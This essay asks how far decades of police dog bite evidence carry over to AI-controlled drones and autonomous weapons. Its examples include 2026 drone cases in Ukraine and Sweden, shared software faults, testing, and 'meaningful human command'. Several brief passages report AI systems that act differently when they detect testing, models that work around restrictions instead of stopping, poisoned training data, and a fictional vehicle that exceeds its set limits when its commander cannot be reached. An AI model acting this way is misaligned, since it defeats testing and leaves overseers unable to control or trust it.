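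The largest drop in injuries on record came from a thorough overhaul of a bad unit in Los Angeles. The evidence supports the combination of new staff, closer supervision, find-and-bark training and warnings, so a department that copied only the cheapest part would have little reason to expect the same result. A unit that is already fairly careful would also have little reason to expect it, because it has far fewer needless bites to prevent.

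The evidence for individual rules is much weaker, because none of these records isolates the effect of a supervisor's approval, a shorter lead, a list of offences, an age limit or a review trigger. Some rules, such as requiring a short lead or banning bites on people in handcuffs, don't need much evidence, but requiring a sergeant's approval does, because the sergeant may simply agree with the handler.

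The City of Grand Rapids study cited the Salt Lake City result when it recommended tighter rules for police dogs. That result is about removing dogs from arrests, so it offers little support for continuing to use them under such rules.

A city could test its own rules more easily than the Salt Lake City study might suggest. Bites were only a few of all the injuries in felony arrests that the study examined, but a police department can count bites alone. If its dogs bite 20 people a year and a new rule halves that, it would record about 40 bites in the two years before the rule and 20 in the two years after. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only a little over 1 per cent of the time.

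To test whether a rule reduces injuries, a department would have to introduce one rule at a time, keep the same definition of a bite throughout, and avoid starting the test just after its worst year. It would also need to count injuries from other kinds of force. Several departments could pool their records and introduce the rule on different dates, so that a change in crime or a national protest wouldn't look like an effect of the rule.

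## How far evidence about dogs applies to AI systems

Thousands of police dog bites have been recorded over several decades. Hardly any such records exist for machines that choose their own targets, so people who want to know how well a human can control these machines have to use evidence from elsewhere. How far the evidence about dogs applies depends on what the machines do and how they go wrong.

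### Three drones and who can stop them

In the best-known police killing by robot, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman in 2016 by detonating explosives on a bomb-disposal robot. They steered the robot by remote control, and it made no choices of its own, so it was closer to a baton than to a patrol dog. Military drones are the clearest recent examples of machines that take over part of the decision.

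On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains how Ukrainian experts think the drone worked. An operator programs it to fly to a place such as a petrol station. As it approaches, its onboard computer looks for a kind of object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and selects one as the final target. The drone was flying in a group of about six. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, so nobody could call them back.

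This account rests on Ukrainian officials and on experts who examined the wreckage. The newspaper's reporters saw the remains of two similar drones, but the article doesn't show the one that killed the three people. Even if the account is right, the deaths don't show that the computer chose badly. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of its target. A person had decided to send it to a petrol station in a city. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people might not have covered this drone, because its target was a tank of gas.

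Ukraine's drones mostly leave the choice of target to a person. In September 2026 its defence ministry announced the results of testing drones from seven makers, according to InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026). Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot steering. První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026) points out that the operator still decides when to switch on the autonomous mode. But Meduza reports that Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

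The third example is a demonstration from January 2026. A small drone over a Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped explosives on it. The drone relied on a map that people had drawn, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that a pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but did not intervene.

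| | Russian drone | Ukrainian drones | Swedish drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use** | Experimental, in combat | In combat | Test range |
| **People decide** | The destination and the kinds of object to attack | Whether to attack, and when to switch on the autonomous mode | The mission and its limits |
| **The machine decides** | The final target | How to follow and hit the target | Which object to attack |
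| **Who can stop it then** | Nobody | The pilot, if the link and controls allow it | A standby pilot |

A pilot who locks a Ukrainian drone onto a vehicle is like a handler who sends a dog at a man in plain view. The Russian operator is more like a handler who releases a dog in a dark building and then drives away.

An army saves little labour if every drone needs a standby pilot, so the number of people per machine will probably fall. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones as plausible within a few years. The parts are cheap. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the computers in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each, and that buyers can get them through resellers although their American maker doesn't sell them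 in Russia.

### One fault in 10,000 machines

Nathan Wood wants operators of AI systems to act as handlers, but in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* he lists several ways a machine differs from a dog. The first is that military AI systems may be networked, so a mistake in one can spread to many weapons. He concludes that handlers need to keep much closer control of such a system than of a dog.

A made-up example shows what changes with scale. Suppose that a dog and a machine each attack the wrong person once in 1,000 deployments, and that each goes out once a day. One dog would then make a mistake about every three years. A fleet of 10,000 machines would average ten mistakes a day, but so would 10,000 dogs. The difference is in how the mistakes cluster and how people can correct them:

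| | One dog | 10,000 dogs | 10,000 machines with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average mistakes a day** | 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| **Mistakes on a very bad day** | 1 | About 20 | 10,000 |
| **Average mistakes in 80 days** | 0.08 | 800 | 800 |
| **Mistakes a year that one correction prevents** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3,650 |

The dogs' mistakes are spread out because each dog has its own temper and training. The figure of 10,000 assumes that something, such as a bad software update, triggers the machines' fault everywhere at once. On the other 999 days out of 1,000, the machines would make no mistakes, and their operators might come to think them perfect. If the trigger were local, such as a person wearing an unusual coat, the machines would also make about ten mistakes a day.

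A shared fault is easier to correct because one software repair can fix every machine, whereas retraining one dog doesn't correct the other 9,999. But somebody has to find the fault first, and Seattle's Force Review Board took an average of 80 days to meet after an incident. In that time, one dog would probably do no further harm, but the fleet would make 800 mistakes on average.

Dogs that have the same training can also share a fault. During the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) recounts that the trainers used their own diesel tanks, and on the battlefield the dogs looked for the smell of Soviet tanks instead of German ones, which ran on petrol. The explosives dogs that alerted to their trainers' marker pens may have had a similar problem. Still, no dog programme is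 likely to spread a fault as widely or as quickly as a software update.

### Getting to know a machine that changes

The case for relying on a handler depends on the handler having seen the dog or machine fail. This case is weaker for AI systems. A police handler may work with one dog for years, but an operator may be responsible for several machines, and a software update can change how they all behave.

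Suppose again that a fault appears once in 1,000 deployments. A handler who takes a dog out once a day for five years has an 84 per cent chance of seeing the fault. An operator who runs each of five machines once a day, and receives new software every 30 days, has only a 14 per cent chance of seeing it before the next version arrives. That version may repair the fault or add another. Operators could make up for this by studying failures in other units, which is much easier for them with a shared log than it is for dog handlers.

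Operators can also draw the wrong conclusions from time spent with a machine. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) imagine a driverless supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers could easily think it has bonded with the sergeant, as a dog might, when a quirk in its programming is giving too much weight to a familiar signal. A soldier who expected loyalty from the vehicle would predict its behaviour badly.

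Wood thinks that soldiers will usually form weaker bonds with machines than with dogs, and that armies should want this. One bomb-disposal soldier ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* suggests pairing each handler with a particular AI program and loading it into a vehicle or aircraft just before use. The handler could then keep working with the same program if the machine were lost. This would preserve familiarity only if the program changed little between missions.

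### Fear, bad data and jamming

Dogs and machines also go wrong for different reasons. Wood writes that dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while AI systems fail because of programming errors, bad or deliberately poisoned training data, or electronic interference from an enemy. A machine's mistake may be a sign of a larger fault, while a dog's is usually tied to one situation.

A frightened person who kicks and screams can excite a dog into holding on, and a drone has the advantage of not reacting this way. But a handler can often see that a dog is tense before it acts, whereas a machine trained on poisoned data may seem normal until a particular input makes it misbehave. The operator therefore has to watch for conditions outside the machine, such as a place or a kind of weather that was missing from its training.

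An opponent can also study a captured machine in a way that nobody can study a dog. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone had no encryption, and according to Meduza, Ukrainian experts could view its stored images of the terrain and code showing what kinds of target it had learned to recognise. This is excellent evidence for an investigator, but it could also help an enemy build decoys or disguise something the machine should avoid.

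Jamming can disrupt a drone that needs a radio link. Removing the link lets the drone keep going despite jamming, but the operator can then no longer stop it. A dog handler doesn't face this trade-off, because a dog that can hear its handler can at least receive the command.

### Two hits in three attempts

AI systems should be much easier to test than dogs. To be 95 per cent confident that a dog or an AI system makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 deployments, a tester needs about 3,000 deployments in a row without a mistake. At one a day, that would take a dog more than eight years. A computer could run 3,000 simulated deployments overnight, although a simulation may leave out whatever causes mistakes in real deployments.

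This advantage matters only if people use it. In the Ukrainian trial, each team had up to three attempts and passed with two hits. A drone that hit its target half the time would have an even chance of passing, and one that hit 70 per cent of the time would have a 78 per cent chance. Six of the seven makers passed. They may have done far more testing of their own, but the official result is weak evidence of reliability.

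The drone test is no evidence of restraint, because the teams only had to hit the vehicle. A drone that would also have locked on to an ambulance could have passed. A dog's bite test with a padded decoy has the same gap. InternetUA reports that the drone test was the first large test of the technology under one scenario with fixed criteria, and that AI-guided hits had already risen tenfold since the start of the year. The army evidently expanded its use of the technology without waiting for thorough testing.

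Some AI systems may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so even thousands of good results may not predict what they will do in the field.

The other advantage of machines is that their makers can build in fixed limits. A programmer can make a drone shut down after ten minutes or turn back at a line on a map, which a dog couldn't understand. But these limits have to cover the relevant danger. The Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly had a narrow list of targets, but the list didn't control where the drone would explode if it hit an obstacle on the way.

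### Crootof on choosing an analogy

These differences may mean that autonomous weapons should not be compared with animals at all. Crootof, a legal scholar, examines four comparisons and finds that each can mislead. If an autonomous weapon is treated as a weapon, its legality depends on whether soldiers can use it lawfully, but if it is treated as a soldier, it must be able to obey the rules itself, which it could not do in 2018. The choice of comparison can therefore determine the legal answer, and both supporters and opponents of a ban switch between comparisons when it suits them. The third comparison, with child soldiers, fails because the law bans their use mainly to protect the children.

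Crootof considers animals the best analogy for autonomous weapons in many ways. Like soldiers, animals act independently and sometimes unpredictably, but they can't learn the laws of war or commit a war crime. She still has three objections. An animal always keeps some independence, whereas programmers can rewrite a machine's instructions, its operator can switch it to a less autonomous mode, and a hacker can take it over. An animal also has one body, while an autonomous weapon may be a network of sensors, vehicles and central computers, or malicious software that copies itself. Finally, there is almost no law about animals in combat to borrow. The only reference to animals in the treaties on the conduct of war is a ban on booby traps attached to them or their carcasses.

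The third objection matters to a lawyer who hopes to apply existing rules to a new weapon, and Crootof concludes that states need new rules. It matters less for judging whether a supervisor can notice a mistake in two seconds, because the dog records are evidence about people as well as dogs. The objection about networks is harder to answer. When armed police surrounded Taki Allen over a bag of crisps, the alert had passed through a camera system, a company's reviewers, a school district's safety staff, a principal and a police officer. None of them handled the system the way one officer handles a dog, so evidence about handlers will be least useful for systems like that.

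### Command set in advance

Hepworth and colleagues draw on a different model of supervision, the relationship between a commander and a junior officer. They think meaningful human control, the usual demand, is the wrong thing to ask for. Definitions of it tend to share four requirements: the operator has training and clear information, the operator has the means and time to intervene, testing has shown the system to be predictable, and someone is accountable for the system from design to retirement.

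The second element causes the trouble, because continuous supervision requires a link that an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person slows the machine down. Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with "meaningful human command", in which a commander tells the machine what to achieve, how much risk to take and when to report back, and the machine works out the rest. Many Western armies already say they direct human subordinates this way. An earlier proposal by the researcher Kate Devitt compares such instructions to the directives patients write about their medical care in case they can no longer speak for themselves.

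Their worked example is a fictional driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and sets the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

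This behaviour is sensible in an ambulance but would be alarming in a weapon. The vehicle went beyond its limits just when nobody could answer, because it calculated that this would serve the commander's purpose. An armed machine that did this might attack outside its permitted area, and approval afterwards couldn't undo the injury. New Zealand's dog instructions set the opposite default by requiring a handler who no longer knows what the dog is doing to call it back.

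Evidence from police dogs supports part of the argument for command, because the important decision is often made before the handler unclips the lead. But a handler who sends a dog into a dark building is already relying on a command given in advance, and that is how Joseph Pettaway died. The dog was given a clear instruction to find whoever was inside, and it did. A command given in advance protects people only if it is narrow enough to exclude those who should not be hurt.

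Hepworth and colleagues also argue that a chain of people is always responsible for a weapon, because people decided to build and use it. Crootof disagrees, at least about criminal law. War crimes generally require a wilful act, so if nobody meant the harm or behaved recklessly, nobody may be guilty. Crootof would make states pay for the harm their autonomous weapons do, whether or not anyone was at fault. Like the old rule about keepers of dangerous animals, this would compensate victims, but it wouldn't give an operator any more control.

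### Dog findings that should carry over

Findings about the people in charge are the most likely to apply to AI systems, because people behave much the same whether they control a dog or a machine. An officer who orders force against a man with his hands up will do harm with an obedient drone just as with an obedient dog. Better recognition software would not protect civilians from an operator who sends a drone to a petrol station in a city.

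The evidence about bad information also applies to AI systems. A robot sent to answer the mistaken burglary report in Pittsburgh would have found Robert Aldred in bed, just as the dog did.

Human reaction time should also limit control of AI systems, possibly more than it limits control of dogs. A person watching ten machines will probably take longer to notice a problem than a handler with one dog.

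Incomplete counts can also mislead people about AI systems, as they do about police dogs. The tenfold rise in AI-guided hits in Ukraine is hard to interpret without the number of launches, and it doesn't show how often the drones hit something other than the intended target. An army that counts only successful strikes would lose its best evidence of how well it controls its drones, as police departments lose such evidence about their dogs when they leave out accidental bites.

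### Dog findings that probably weaken

Slow release should be a smaller problem for machines. Dogs hold on partly because biting excites and rewards them, which is not true of a drone with a working link to its operator. The finding still applies in part, because designers can leave out the link, and some AI models have worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

Investigators should also need to rely less on the operator's account than they do on a dog handler's, if the machine's log survives and the operator's employer hands it over. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could examine the wreckage because it had landed on their side.

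The Salt Lake City study found no clear rise in injuries when police worked without dogs. That result is also weaker evidence outside policing, because police can often wait, while soldiers under missile attack can't. It would be more relevant to a police department considering an armed robot, since the department's officers would have the same alternatives as Salt Lake City's.

### Dog findings that may reverse

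Handlers can influence their dogs' judgement, but with AI systems the influence mostly runs the other way, because people tend to defer to machines (automation bias). Testers can prevent a handler from cueing a dog by hiding the answer from the handler, whereas an operator needs to reach a judgement before seeing the machine's output. Even that may not be enough, since many participants in the simulated drone experiments decided first and then changed their minds when the robot's answer differed from theirs.

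Looking for people with unusually many incidents may also fail to reveal problems with AI systems. A dog squad's supervisor can start with the few handlers who account for a large share of incidents, as in Queensland. But if thousands of operators use the same faulty model, each may have only one or two bad incidents, so none will stand out. Supervisors would find the fault sooner by comparing incidents across operators, for example by checking whether the mistakes happened in the same weather or soon after the same update.

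The argument from officers' safety could also reverse when an AI system has a remote operator. Police defend sending a dog ahead because an officer who meets an armed man in a doorway may have to shoot. An operator several kilometres away does not face that danger, and can usually risk losing a machine while waiting for a clearer view. Supervisors should therefore expect more restraint from distant operators. It is less certain that operators will show it, because people may find it easier to do harm through a machine than with their own hands.
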